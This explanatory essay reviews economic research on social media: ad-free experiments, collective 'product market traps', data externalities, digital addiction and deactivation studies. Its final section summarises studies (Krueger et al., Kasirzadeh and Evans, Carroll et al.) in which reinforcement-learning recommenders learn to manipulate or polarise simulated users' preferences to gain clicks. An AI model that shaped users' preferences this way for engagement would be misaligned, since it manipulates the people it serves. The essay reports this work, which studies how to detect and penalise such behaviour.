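|---|---|---|
| Change in advertising | Ad load 82% lower | Same number, worse match |
| Active time over six weeks | +6%, not statistically significant | No clear change |
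| Active time over nineteen weeks | +5%, not statistically significant | −13%, or 1.7 minutes a day |
| Payment asked to leave for four weeks | No clear change | No clear change |

The number of advertisements barely affected how much time users spent. Time rose 6 per cent when ad load fell 82 per cent, an elasticity of about −0.07, so halving the advertisements would increase time spent by less than 4 per cent. When the researchers reduced the influence of a few extremely heavy users, the increase became statistically significant but stayed small.

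More surprisingly, people who saw untargeted advertisements gradually used Facebook less. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues conclude that both users and the platform may benefit from targeting. The 13 per cent fall in minutes is fairly fragile, because it was no longer statistically significant when they calculated the margin of error more cautiously, although it held up when they gave heavy users less weight. And if people spent 1.7 fewer minutes a day on Facebook without asking for any less money to leave it, those minutes may not have been worth much to them, so targeted advertisements could keep people on the site without making it more valuable to them.

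The study was too small to measure willingness to accept precisely, but a much larger one had already done so. Since 2013, Facebook has randomly assigned 0.5 per cent of its users to a newsfeed without advertisements for as long as they keep their accounts. For *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues surveyed 53,083 people in 13 countries in 2022, some from this group and some with ordinary feeds. Each person got a single offer of between $5 and $100 to leave Facebook for a month, with a chance that the offer would be carried out. The median amount users wanted was $31.95 without advertisements and $31.04 with them. The survey would probably have detected a gap of $3.18 or more.

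People shown advertisements also spent 9.4 per cent less time on Facebook, about what the browser experiment would lead one to expect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues can't tell whether the advertisements sent people to other sites or displaced posts that would have kept them on Facebook longer. Four of the seven authors worked for Meta and a fifth had done so during the research, which is a reason for some caution, but Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found the same insensitivity without Meta's cooperation.

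### Whether a tolerated price is a fair one

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues infer that advertising persists because it is an efficient way to earn revenue from people who hate paying but hardly mind advertisements. They write that it "does not appear to reflect consumer exploitation". In their simulations, an advertising-funded Facebook leaves users better off than a subscription-funded one and earns about as much.

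This is quite convincing as a claim about advertisements, because two very different experiments found that removing them makes little difference to how much people use or value Facebook. The comparison with subscriptions is weaker, because nobody in the browser experiment had to pay anything. The researchers estimated what people would pay to keep Facebook by multiplying the amount they wanted for leaving by 0.05, a ratio from an earlier survey. A user who asked for $50 to leave would count as willing to pay $2.50 to stay. People do usually demand far more to give something up than they would pay to get it, but a less extreme ratio would probably make subscriptions look more attractive.

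The inference also assumes that the quality of the content stays the same, as Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues acknowledge. A person who uses an extension to hide advertisements still gets a feed from a company that earns more when people scroll for longer. Earlier work by some of the same researchers suggests that this incentive can lead platforms to favour toxic posts. If advertising makes the feed worse, it does so equally for both groups in either experiment, so comparing the groups cannot detect the effect.

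Advertisements are also only part of the loss of privacy, since Facebook kept collecting data about the people who saw none. Prince and Wallsten, in *How Much is Privacy Worth Around the World and Across Platforms*, found that people asked for less money to receive advertisements than to grant any other permission in the study. In Argentina, Colombia and Mexico, the average person would even pay a little to receive them. German respondents, however, wanted $15.43 a month to share their bank balance. Someone can be relaxed about advertisements and still object to what a company knows about her, and neither Facebook experiment varied what Facebook knew about its users.

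Perhaps the evidence hardest to reconcile with the idea of a fair exchange comes from the paper itself. Advertisements make up about 13 per cent of the average Facebook feed, but some people see far more than others, and lasting differences between users account for 67 per cent of the daily variation. The model predicts that a profit-maximising company will show more advertisements to people who won't cut back in response, and fewer to people whose presence keeps others on the platform. Users with many friends did see fewer advertisements, and those whom the researchers predicted to be most sensitive had ad loads nearly two percentage points lower than the rest.

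Economists call this price discrimination, and it is common in other markets, but a social media company can use data about a user to work out how much advertising she will tolerate. She may tolerate it because advertisements don't bother her, or because she has nowhere else to go. When the researchers changed the advertisements, they found little sign of people moving to or from rival platforms, which fits either explanation.

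### Collective traps

Both Facebook experiments measure what the service is worth to someone who would leave by herself. If her friends all stay, part of the $31 compensates her for being left out. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) designed an experiment to separate that compensation from the value of the service itself. Their main sample of students at colleges across the United States included 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users.

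They first asked how much money a student would want to deactivate her account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. They then asked how much she would want if all the other participating students at her university had also been offered money to deactivate. Finally, they asked whether she would need to be paid to have the platform switched off for all the participants, including herself, or would give up money to make it happen. A computer drew the offers and some of the choices could be carried out, so students had a reason to answer honestly.

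| Average value to current users of four weeks' access | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment wanted to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment wanted when others have been asked to quit | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |

The average user would want $55 to leave TikTok and would also pay $24 to be rid of it. These answers are consistent if being the only one without TikTok is worse than having it. Let u(1, X) be a student's well-being when she uses the platform along with a fraction X of other people, and u(0, X) her well-being when they use it and she doesn't. Bursztyn and colleagues set u(0, 0), a world where nobody uses it, to zero. A student is in what they call a product market trap if

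u(1, X) > u(0, X) and u(1, X) < 0.

The user is better off using the platform than abstaining, but she would be even better off if it didn't exist. With the TikTok averages, u(1, X) is −$24 and u(1, X) − u(0, X) is $55, so u(0, X) is −$79. Taken at face value, being left out for four weeks leaves the average user $79 worse off than if nobody on campus had the app. The usual measure would count the $55 as a benefit of TikTok.

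By this test, 60 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users placed a negative value on the platform. Students put a large positive value on everyone having navigation apps, so a general dislike of technology doesn't explain the result. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) report in a later policy brief, *Product market traps in social media*, that among users who would rather the platform didn't exist, the most common reason for staying was fear of missing out, given by 76 per cent on Instagram and 40 per cent on TikTok. Some instead mentioned addiction, a self-control problem that could keep a person on an app even if she had no friends there.

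The size of the trap is much less certain than its existence. Only 57 per cent of the TikTok users and 46 per cent of the Instagram users the researchers approached were willing to join a deactivation study, and the others probably like the platforms more. Among the Instagram users who refused, 39 per cent said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57 per cent of those who agreed. The TikTok results are harder to reconcile, because 60 per cent of users would give up money for a campus-wide break but only 33 per cent said they would prefer a world without TikTok. Users may find a month off with everybody else more appealing than losing the app for good. Students are also unusually exposed to what their peers are doing. In addition, some of the researchers have founded a company, Nomo, that organises collective breaks from social media.

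Even so, the result limits what the advertising experiments can prove. If people ask for just as much money to leave Facebook with or without advertisements, the advertisements don't bother them much, but the amount they ask for is no evidence that they are glad Facebook exists. Rafael Jiménez-Durán co-wrote both the paper on ad loads and the paper on traps, and their findings are compatible, since advertising could be the least unpleasant way to fund a service that many users wish nobody had.

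A trap also gives companies a reason to make things worse for people who don't join. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that TikTok hides comments from people without an account and X blocks full threads. Such restrictions can raise the number of users without improving the service. Leaving as a group may not be a complete escape, since friends can easily meet again on another platform. When Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues had groups of peers limit their time on TikTok and Instagram together, the participants spent more time on other social apps than people in earlier experiments who had quit alone.

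### When other people's data gives you away

Privacy has a similar problem, because one person's data can reveal something about another, as in the earlier pregnancy example. This is called a data externality. The MIT students who gave up their friends' privacy for a small incentive did something similar, but more directly.

Suppose a company wants to know whether Leila is looking for a new job. Without any data, it would be right half the time. With data from her colleagues, who have similar habits and have watched the same videos about CVs, it is right 85 per cent of the time, and with Leila's own data, 88 per cent. Refusing to share her data would lower the company's accuracy by only three percentage points, so she might as well take the free app. Her colleagues can each make the same calculation. Everyone accepts little in return for their data because the others have already shared theirs,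 although as a group they might have paid a good deal to prevent the company from making accurate predictions about them.

This makes resignation seem more reasonable than it did at first. The three in four distrustful users who told Morning Consult that their data was too hard to protect may have been partly right. Jon Callas of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, calls this attitude "privacy nihilism" and objects that advertisers mostly want recent data, so anyone who starts blocking trackers today soon becomes harder to target. His point holds for a user's own past data, which goes stale, but blocking trackers protects her less against inferences from what similar people are doing this week.

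In a model by Choi and co-authors, which Natvik and Tangerås summarise, a platform that collects data about its users also reduces the privacy of people who haven't joined. Staying out is then worth less, so the platform can charge its users more. This closely resembles the fear of missing out, since in both cases other people's membership makes it worse to stay away.

Natvik and Tangerås argue that the exchange can go wrong even without data externalities. They model a single free platform funded by personalised advertising. Users in the model sensibly weigh a better experience against the loss of privacy, and they use the platform about as much as they should. But the platform can still invest too much in AI that analyses their data, because users, not the platform, lose out when better-targeted offers leave them with less of the benefit from what they buy. They also explain that platforms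 don't pay people for their data because users could then earn money by having bots scroll. Real users know less about the terms than users in the model do, so the model probably understates the problem.

### Meta's paid and less personalised options in Europe

The European Union has come closest to testing these explanations on a large scale. In 2023 Meta introduced a paid version of Facebook and Instagram there without advertisements, while people who didn't pay had to accept personalised advertising. In April 2025 the European Commission found that this arrangement breached the Digital Markets Act, a law for the largest platforms, and fined Meta €200 million. The Commission objected that users had no equivalent version that relied on less of their data. In December 2025 it announced that, from January 2026, Meta would let EU users choose between sharing all their data for fully personalised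 advertising and sharing less for less personalised advertising.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues simulated a choice much like Meta's original one, and about 17 per cent of users took the subscription. Profits and users' well-being hardly changed. The 17 per cent is a forecast from the behaviour of American desktop users, and it relies on the same assumption that people would pay a twentieth of what they would demand. Low actual uptake would show that few people will pay Meta's price to avoid advertisements, but not that the rest are happy to share their data, since a person might object both to the data collection and to paying a company to stop it.

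A free option with less personalisation is a better test because price doesn't affect the choice. If most people chose it, that would cast serious doubt on the idea that users willingly trade data for a more relevant service. If few did, the order and wording of the choices could be a large part of the reason, since both easily swayed the students at MIT and the people valuing their Facebook data. To separate indifference from inertia, Meta or a regulator would need to randomise which option came first and which was the default. Even then, each user would be choosing alone, so the results could not show how many people would leave if their friends left with them.

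## Whether the content users choose is what they want

Someone who accepts the exchange also relies on the platform to work out what she wants. The platform infers this almost entirely from what she does, so if she watches a dozen cooking videos in a row, it will show her more. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a platform to the host of a party where a guest has absent-mindedly eaten most of a bowl of crisps. The host could conclude that she loves crisps and refill the bowl, when she was hoping somebody would move it out of reach. If she had finished the salad instead, she would probably have wanted more.

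Critics such as Chopra blame the money companies make from longer visits, but Kleinberg and colleagues leave profit out and imagine a company that only wants to make its users happy. They show that such a company can still make users worse off if it assumes that whatever holds their attention is what they want.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

In their model, a user looks at one item after another, and two selves share control of what she does. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. If it likes the item, she moves on to the next one automatically. If it doesn't, the reflective self decides whether to stay, allowing for the chance that the impulsive self will take over again. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app at all.

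Four numbers determine how the visit goes:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while she is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else she could do in the time an item takes.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness".

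For an average of 1/(1 − q) items, the user gets something out of the visit. Then her reflective self has had enough, but she carries on for as long as each item appeals to her impulsive self, which adds p/(1 − p) items on average. She gains nothing from these and still loses the time. Adding the two parts together gives:

items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

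If the user's welfare would be negative, she doesn't open the app, and both numbers are zero. Raising either p or q makes the visit longer. Raising p leaves her worse off, while raising q leaves her better off if the items are worth more to her than the time they take.

Suppose every video lasts a minute and is worth 15 cents to a user while she is interested, and her time is worth 10 cents a minute. She wants ten minutes of videos on average, so q is 0.9. Feed A's videos come to a natural end, and p is 0.2. Feed B's videos are just as good but end on cliffhangers, and p is 0.8.

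| | Feed A | Feed B |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes she wants | 10 | 10 |
| Extra minutes | 0.25 | 4 |
| Average visit | 10.25 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Welfare per visit | 47.5 cents | 10 cents |

She stays 37 per cent longer on Feed B but gets nearly four-fifths less benefit from it. A company that tested both feeds and measured only the length of visits would choose Feed B.

The company could also have reached an average visit of 14 minutes by improving Feed A so that she stayed interested for 13.75 minutes instead of 10. Her welfare would then have risen to about 66 cents. The average visit is the same length in both cases, so the company can't use that figure to tell whether it has helped or harmed her.

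If the company makes Feed B still more moreish, her visits get longer until p reaches five-sixths, when she spends 15 minutes per visit and gets no net benefit. If p rises any further, she stops opening the app. The company sees engagement rise steadily until she, by then one of its heaviest users, abruptly leaves.

### When longer use means more welfare

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the feed with the longest visits is worse for users than another available feed, it must either be more moreish than the feed that is best for them or hold their interest for longer while giving them less per item. For example, a ten-part series on fixing a tap might replace one short video that would have been enough. If none of the content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, a company that maximises the length of visits will come close to maximising users' welfare.

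Content that is hard to stop watching is often enjoyable too. Making a feed funnier, for example, probably makes it both more enjoyable and harder to stop watching, so it could improve users' welfare up to a point and then reduce it. A general rule against content that is hard to stop watching would therefore remove some things people are glad to have.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a company could use surveys to check whether the changes that lengthen visits also make users more satisfied. The company would have to compare different versions of the feed, because comparing long and short visits to the same feed could mislead it. A very long visit often means that the user stayed interested. By the model's formulas, longer visits to Feed B are better for the user on average once they pass about nine minutes, even though she would be much better off with Feed A.

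Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the real ones, which is a philosophical choice as much as a psychological one. They also assume that users can predict how worthwhile a visit will be. They show that a well-meaning company could misread its users, but experiments are needed to find out how often companies do.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared what Twitter showed people with what they said they wanted. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement ranking chose for them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each person followed. They mixed the two sets in random order and asked each user, for every tweet, whether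 they wanted to see more like it.

Users rated the tweets chosen by the engagement ranking only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the newest tweets. (A standard deviation measures how much ratings typically vary. A rise of 0.06 would move a rating from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd.) Among political tweets, Milli and colleagues found that users rated the ranking's choices 0.18 standard deviations lower than the newest ones. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking than with the newest tweets first. Evidently, the extra time came with very little extra satisfaction overall, and users were less satisfied with the political tweets.

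Anger was a large part of the difference. Readers judged the writers of the political tweets chosen by the ranking to be 0.75 standard deviations angrier. The ranking also favoured tweets hostile to the reader's political opponents or to her own side, and left readers with a lower opinion of their opponents. After reading the tweets it chose, readers felt angrier but also slightly happier.

A common objection to surveys like this is that people report the preferences they wish they had. Someone may sincerely ask for long articles about pensions and then never open one. Milli and colleagues built a third feed for each user from the ten tweets the user said they most wanted, and the results offer a partial check on this objection. The feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the user's political opponents and less hostility towards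 the user's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. People trying to look open-minded would presumably have asked for more tweets from their opponents and less hostility towards them.

That result also counts against treating stated preferences as an ideal. A company that followed them could give people a calmer feed with less from the other side. But the third feed could draw on only about twenty tweets per person, and Twitter's ranking had chosen half of them. Users might have welcomed polite disagreement if there had been more of it to choose from.

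### Paying people to scroll less

Survey answers don't commit people to anything, so a stronger test is whether they will restrict their own future use. For *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 and had them install an Android app that recorded their screen time. The researchers studied Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, treating them as one group of tempting apps.

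Their model resembles the one with two selves but includes habit. If x is how much a person uses the apps in one period and s is her accumulated habit, then her habit in the next period is

next s = ρ × (s + x)

where ρ is between 0 and 1 and determines how much of the habit carries over. When she plans ahead, she values her use at u(x, s). When the time comes, she acts as if its value were u(x, s) + γx, where γ is the strength of temptation. If γ is above zero, she uses the apps more than she would have chosen in advance.

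To measure habit, the researchers paid a random quarter of participants $2.50 for each hour by which they reduced their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. After the payments stopped, these participants used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less over the three weeks after that. They had predicted this lasting effect fairly accurately, so they understood that the apps were habit-forming. Yet they hardly cut down in the three weeks before the payments began, even though doing so would have made the later reduction easier.

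To measure temptation, the researchers gave a random 60 per cent of participants a tool for setting daily limits on their apps, with any change taking effect the next day. Participants were not paid to use it, but 78 per cent set limits that constrained them and kept those limits through the final weeks. Average use across everyone with the tool fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. People who were happy with how much they used their apps would have little reason to give up money for it.

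Combining the two results, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems account for 31 per cent of use, or 48 minutes a day. Of those, 22 minutes came directly from the experiment, and the rest come from the model, in which scrolling less today also weakens tomorrow's habit. The 48-minute estimate therefore depends on assumptions about how habits fade and how demand responds, although most of the alternative assumptions the researchers tried gave a higher figure. They also assumed that the limits removed all temptation, which probably makes the estimate too low, since some participants could override their limits immediately.

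The share might be lower for people in general, because participants had volunteered for the study and a survey guided them through setting limits that matched their ideal screen time. A tool that users had to find in a settings menu would have had less effect. The experiment also took place early in the pandemic and before short videos had spread to most platforms, so the share could be quite different now.

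People vary widely around the average of a third. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, reports that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants but more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. The brief puts the average loss at $4.62 per person over three weeks. This would add up to about $20 billion a year for all American users, compared with estimated benefits of between $50 billion and more than $300 billion from individual platforms. People can spend too long on something and still be better off having it. But some of those estimates may count not being left out as a benefit, which would overstate the platforms' value.

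### Habit, regret and clinical addiction

Economists use "addiction" to mean a habit combined with a self-control problem, a much looser standard than a doctor's. Participants still used the apps less after the payments stopped, which is good evidence of habit, meaning that use today increases use tomorrow. It doesn't show that the habit is bad, since someone who learns to enjoy a language forum, or gets to know people there, will also come back more.

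It is easier to ask people about regret. About 40 per cent of participants said they would ideally cut their phone use by more than a fifth, while 42 per cent wanted no change. These answers may reflect a general feeling that one should be doing something better, and they cover everything people do on their phones. The limits are better evidence because people acted on their regret and accepted the consequences for weeks. But the limits don't reveal a problem that people don't realise they have. Participants without the limits or payments underestimated their use over the next three weeks by about 6 minutes a day, even after being reminded of their recent use of the apps.

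A person with a clinical addiction struggles to control a behaviour and persists in it despite harmful consequences. The DSM-5, American psychiatry's diagnostic manual, recognises gambling disorder but has no entry for social media addiction. In the baseline survey, 41 per cent of participants reported often or always experiencing at least one behaviour that Allcott and colleagues classify under severe addiction, such as trying and failing to cut down. One such answer is far from enough for a diagnosis, and the survey did not establish how much harm people had suffered.

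Courts apply yet another standard. In March 2026, in the first social media addiction case to reach trial, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in designing their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages. The verdict concerned the companies' conduct and the harm to one plaintiff, so it doesn't show how many users have a disorder.

### What happens when people leave

People who scroll past the point where it does them any good might feel better after a break. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues tested this in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), using the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. They asked 2,743 Facebook users how much they would have to be paid to deactivate their accounts for those weeks. Of the 61 per cent who would accept less than $102, they paid a random half to deactivate.

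The people who left spent more time with friends and family, and more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news and were less politically polarised. Their overall wellbeing rose by 0.09 standard deviations, and they continued to use Facebook less after the experiment. Paying people to scroll less in 2020 raised wellbeing by the same amount, but mainly through better concentration, and the changes in happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety were not statistically significant.

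*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, conducted before the 2020 presidential election with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. A randomly chosen 27 per cent were offered $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks. The rest were offered $25 to stay off for only the first week, so the experiment measured the effect of five further weeks away.

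On an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, the longer break improved Facebook users' scores by 0.060 standard deviations and Instagram users' by 0.041. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they had tested. By comparison, the average psychological intervention in one large review improved people's emotional state by 0.27 standard deviations. Some of the researchers were Meta employees, but the independent academics had the final say on the analysis, and Meta could not block publication.

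People who left Facebook shifted most of the freed time to other apps on their phones, and people who left Instagram shifted all of it. The experiment therefore came closer to measuring the effect of replacing one app with others, especially for Instagram. It is a poor guide to what would happen if people spent less time on their phones altogether.

Some researchers doubt that giving up social media has any benefit. PsyPost describes a review that pooled experiments on quitting and found no statistically significant change in positive feelings, negative feelings or life satisfaction. This is compatible with a very small benefit. An experiment with two equal groups would need nearly 9,000 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.06 standard deviations, and no experiment before the 2020 election study had come close to that size. But an effect that small won't make much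 difference to most people.

In *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, Felton (2026) argues that small effects in these experiments do not show that social media did little harm to teenagers. For example, if a girl has spent two years comparing herself with influencers, three weeks without Instagram may do little to break the habit, even though three weeks on it might have been enough to start it. Her friends also remain online during the experiment, so she still lives among people whose behaviour social media has affected. Felton concludes that experiments in which individuals quit for a few weeks are a poor test of whether social media caused the decline in teenagers' mental health, but doesn't claim that it did.

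Surveys can cover longer periods and younger people, but they make it hard to separate cause from effect. Deseret News (2026) reports that 15-year-olds across 47 countries who use social media for more than seven hours a day have much lower wellbeing than those who use it for less than an hour. But unhappiness may lead teenagers to spend more time online. The World Happiness Report (2026), which includes this comparison, also finds that a sense of belonging at school is linked about six times as strongly to life satisfaction as social media use is. In their own data from the 2020 election, Allcott and colleagues found that standard non-randomised methods gave biased answers, and that the direction of the bias was unpredictable.

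### Need, habit or the cost of leaving

The prices people put on Facebook are hard to interpret. In *Social media, wasting time, and product traps*, Sunstein (2026) reports a nationally representative American survey in which the median Facebook user would pay $5 a month to use the site but wanted $99 a month to stop. The second figure is about twenty times the first, far above the ratio of about two to one that is common for other goods. Sunstein suggests that for some users Facebook may be a "wasting time good", something they choose to use but consider nearly worthless on reflection. He also suspects that many of the low offers were protests against being charged for something that has always been free.

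Participants in the experiment before the 2018 midterms were a little happier after a month without Facebook, but the median participant still wanted $86 to stay away for another month, compared with $100 at the start. Sunstein thinks people may have adjusted their original figure without reconsidering it, or failed to notice such a small improvement. They may also have disliked being off Facebook while others were on it, which fits the evidence on collective traps. His other explanation, which is more favourable to Facebook, is that people value things that questions about mood don't capture, such as understanding politics or hearing from a cousin, and may knowingly accept a little more anxiety in return.

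Some evidence supports that explanation. Most participants in the screen-time experiment thought their smartphone made their life better, and only 19 per cent thought it made their life worse. The TikTok users who felt more in control with a less personalised feed also enjoyed it less. Someone can reasonably prefer an enjoyable hour to a disciplined one, and what she wants on reflection does not automatically matter more than what she wants in the moment.

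On average, people in these experiments were no worse off after several weeks without Facebook or Instagram. If a need is something whose absence harms a person, most of them did not need these platforms. But the experiments left out the people most likely to need them. In 2018 the researchers excluded the 39 per cent of the sample who wanted $102 or more to leave, and in 2020 they recruited only people willing to leave for $25 a week. Participants in the 2020 study could also keep using Messenger and WhatsApp, so a migrant whose family talks in a group chat would have kept the chat, which was probably what she needed.

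Most adults' sense that they need a feed probably comes more from habit and the difficulty of leaving while their friends stay than from actual need. Habit and weak self-control account for perhaps a third of the time people spend scrolling on average, and for much more among a minority. The difficulty of leaving helps explain why people keep accounts they would pay almost nothing for. A daily limit can help people who scroll longer than they mean to, but it won't do much for those who would happily delete the app if their friends did too.

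## Whether feeds change what users want

Keeping someone scrolling for longer is different from changing what she wants to see. Suppose Amina, the marathon runner, begins the year watching training videos and ends it watching videos about extreme fasting. She may always have been curious about fasting, and the feed started showing her videos that matched. A friend at her running club may have got her interested, and the feed then adjusted. Or the videos themselves may have created the interest. Only the third case is a preference shift, a change in what a user wants that the system serving her has caused, but her click history could look the same in all three.

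A platform's overall figures are ambiguous too. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that a news feed full of inflammatory stories may drive moderate readers away. The average reader then looks more extreme, although nobody has changed their mind.

### Why changing a user can pay

Suppose a feed shows a user one post in each of ten rounds. She clicks on mild political posts with probability 0.6, no matter how many she has seen. She clicks on the first extreme post she sees with probability 0.4, but seeing it raises the probability to 0.9 for every extreme post after that.

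| Expected clicks | First round | Each later round | All ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild posts only | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6 |
| Extreme posts only | 0.4 | 0.9 | 8.5 |

A short-sighted system compares 0.6 with 0.4 and picks the mild post. The user still hasn't seen an extreme post, so the comparison is the same in every round, and the system gets 6 expected clicks in total. A system trained to maximise clicks over all ten rounds picks extreme posts and gets 0.4 + 9 × 0.9 = 8.5. It gives up 0.2 expected clicks in the first round and gains 0.3 in each of the other nine.

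The system doesn't have to look far ahead for this to pay. Over just two rounds, extreme posts already win by 1.3 clicks to 1.2. Engineers usually make a system value later clicks less by multiplying them by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each round of delay. Extreme posts are then the better choice if

0.3 × (γ + γ² + … + γ⁹) > 0.2,

which is true when γ is above about 0.4.

The same calculation would apply to jazz. If a listener needs to hear one jazz record before she starts to enjoy jazz, the long-horizon system will play her one, and she may well be grateful. A score based on clicks doesn't show whether a user has acquired a taste or been radicalised.

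A short-sighted system can also change the user's preferences. If it shows her one extreme post just to test her interest, her click probability jumps to 0.9, and the system will choose extreme posts from then on. Her preferences shift as they would under a far-sighted system, even though the short-sighted system had no incentive to shift them. A preference shift is therefore weak evidence that a system planned it.

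### Simulated users

To test whether software discovers such strategies by itself, researchers have mostly used simulated users, whose preferences they can read directly. The systems that choose content for these simulated users often learn through reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training adjusts it towards those that earn a higher score.

Krueger and colleagues distinguish between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive is present if some behaviour would raise the system's score, revealed if a capable enough system would learn that behaviour in training, and pursued if the system actually behaves that way. In the example above, the incentive to show extreme posts is present for both systems, but training does not reveal it to the short-sighted one.

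A company could accidentally reveal a hidden incentive. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a simple game in which a learner that cooperates loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. A learner scored only on the current round should never cooperate, and with ordinary training the learners almost never did. They then added a common tuning method that trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Learners that happened to cooperate did better over time, so the method copied them, and cooperation often took over even though the scoring had not changed. Something similar could plausibly happen at a company that tries several short-sighted feeds for a month and keeps the one that brings the most people back.

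They also built a toy news recommender in which showing a story always makes a reader more interested in similar ones. With the tuning method, the recommender predicted clicks more accurately, and readers' interests changed faster and further. Only recommenders that were more than 60 per cent accurate caused more change than the ordinary ones, which suggests that a system has to be fairly accurate before it can exploit this incentive.

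Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, define more strictly when a recommender exploits its influence on users' preferences. They compare the recommender a company has trained with the one that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' preferences. If the two would make different recommendations in some situation, the company's recommender exploits what they call user tampering. This definition excludes feeds that change people by accident.

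Their simulation has five users, ranging from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing, and three news sources, one left-wing, one centrist and one right-wing. The strongly left-wing user starts with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance for each of the others. Whenever users see an article from the opposing side, they become more likely to click on articles from their own, up to a limit of 75 per cent. The recommender makes 30 recommendations to each user and gets a point for every click.

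With left-wing users, the trained recommender used roughly the first quarter of the session to infer their politics. In the second quarter it mainly showed them right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on, and in the second half it showed them left-wing articles, which they now clicked on much more. It followed the same pattern with right-wing users, with the two kinds of article swapped. The centrist, whom the polarisation rule didn't affect, got mostly centrist articles. The strategy also generalised to simulated users who were not used in training.

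The system gained surprisingly few extra clicks by polarising people. A crude rule that picked sources at random for the first ten articles, then stuck with whichever had done best, got about as many clicks. Training still repeatedly produced the polarising strategy. This is more worrying than if the strategy had been far better, because a company could end up with such a system for almost no commercial benefit.

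Short-sighted systems also do poorly in the simulations in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), where users gradually adopt preferences that they expect the feed to satisfy. The simulations also make users with certain preferences behave less randomly, so that a feed can engage them more easily. The paper evaluates each system's choices by the preferences users had at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed with a feed that chose at random.

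| Value of the chosen content, judged by | Short-sighted system | Long-horizon system |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| Starting preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| Preferences after a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 |

The long-horizon system got 31 per cent more engagement, and a company's usual statistics would record only that gain. Judged by the users' starting preferences, its content would have had slightly negative value. But the short-sighted system's content also lost about two-thirds of its value when judged the same way.

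A company can't read its users' preferences directly, as researchers can in a simulation, so Carroll and colleagues trained a model on 7,500 simulated click histories to predict how preferences would change under a recommender that nobody had yet used. The predictions were good enough to rank recommenders by how much unwanted change they caused, and the researchers could then penalise that change in training. The method still requires an assumption about how people's choices reflect their preferences. It also uses a random feed as the baseline for how preferences would "naturally" have developed, which is an odd standard.

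All of these results depend on the researchers' rules for how simulated users behave. Krueger and colleagues assume that seeing a story makes a reader want more like it. Kasirzadeh and Evans assume that seeing the other side's articles makes a reader want more from her own side, based on research in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarisation. A right-wing article would therefore push a left-wing reader in opposite directions in the two simulations. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive. The simulations are good evidence that learning systems will influence people's preferences if they can, but they can't show whether real feeds are able to do this, or how strongly.

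### How far ahead real feeds plan

Most feeds seem to look much less far ahead than the recommenders in the worrying simulations. Recommenders are "almost invariably trained to optimize short-term metrics", according to *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2023), which describes work at Spotify. Even the systems that used reinforcement learning mostly had short horizons. One that YouTube tested looked ahead only to the end of a viewing session. A news recommender used a discount factor of 0.4, which would put it almost exactly at the break-even point in the example with mild and extreme posts.

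Part of the reason is that long-term effects are very hard to measure. Maystre and colleagues compare this to working out how one unhealthy meal affects a person's lifetime health. Spotify dealt with the problem by assuming that podcasts matter in the long run mainly because listeners form a habit of returning to particular shows. Its system predicts which shows a listener will keep returning to, which are often not the ones she is most likely to try. In one test, the system increased listening time from recommendations by 81 per cent over 60 days for the users it affected.

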